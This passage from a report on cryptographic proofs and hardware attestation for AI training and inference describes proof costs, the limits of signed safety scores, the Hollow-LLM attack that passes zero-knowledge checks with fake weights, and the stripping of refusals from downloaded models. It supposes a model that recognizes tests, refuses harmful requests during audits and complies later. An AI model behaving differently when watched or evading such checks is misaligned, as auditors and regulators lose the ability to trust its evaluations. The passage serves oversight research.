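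Cryptographic proofs of training don't rely on secure hardware, but they are much further from covering a full run. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) tested models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters. Proving a 512-token piece of training took from 16 seconds for the smallest model to 131 seconds for the largest, plus the time needed to commit to the weights. To study filtering, O'Brien and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, which is more than a billion such pieces. Proving all of them would take far too long, so any practical scheme would have to prove only a sample.

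### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof or attestation shows that a particular computation ran, but the model used may still have bad values. Bicakci points out that attestation can show a grant applicant that the agency used the declared model and scoring rules on the unaltered application, but not that the score was fair. A signed safety score is similarly limited by the quality of the test that produced it.

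Scaramuzza and colleagues cite the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which cars' software behaved differently during emissions tests. Verifying the software's identity would not have helped, because the same software ran in the laboratory and on the road. Similarly, a language model that recognizes tests could refuse every harmful request in an attested audit and comply later, even though every signature was genuine. Proofs therefore can't replace deeper forms of inspection, which also miss some hidden behaviours.

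A commitment to the weights alone would not have detected the 2025 change to Grok, because the xAI employee who made it altered the model's standing instructions. Song's system commits to hidden instructions and sampling rules as well as weights, and Bicakci's system records the prompt template and the scoring rules.

*Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) showed that a company can pass some zero-knowledge checks with secret weights that look like a large model but perform only a small model's computation.

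### Downloaded copies

All of these methods require someone who can reject an answer that comes without valid evidence. A company's customers can do that, as can a regulator. But a person who removes the refusals from a downloaded model usually both runs and uses it, so they have no reason to ask for proof.

The altered weights would no longer match the official commitment, but the stripped model would still run. Its owner could even commit to the altered weights and produce valid proofs that they generated each answer.

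Casper and colleagues considered a different option, in which a developer locks an encrypted model to protected processors running approved software. Customers could run the model but not read or change its weights. This would no longer be an open-weight release, because outside researchers could study the model only in ways the approved software allowed. The people with the most reason to attack the hardware would also have physical possession of it and as much time as they needed.
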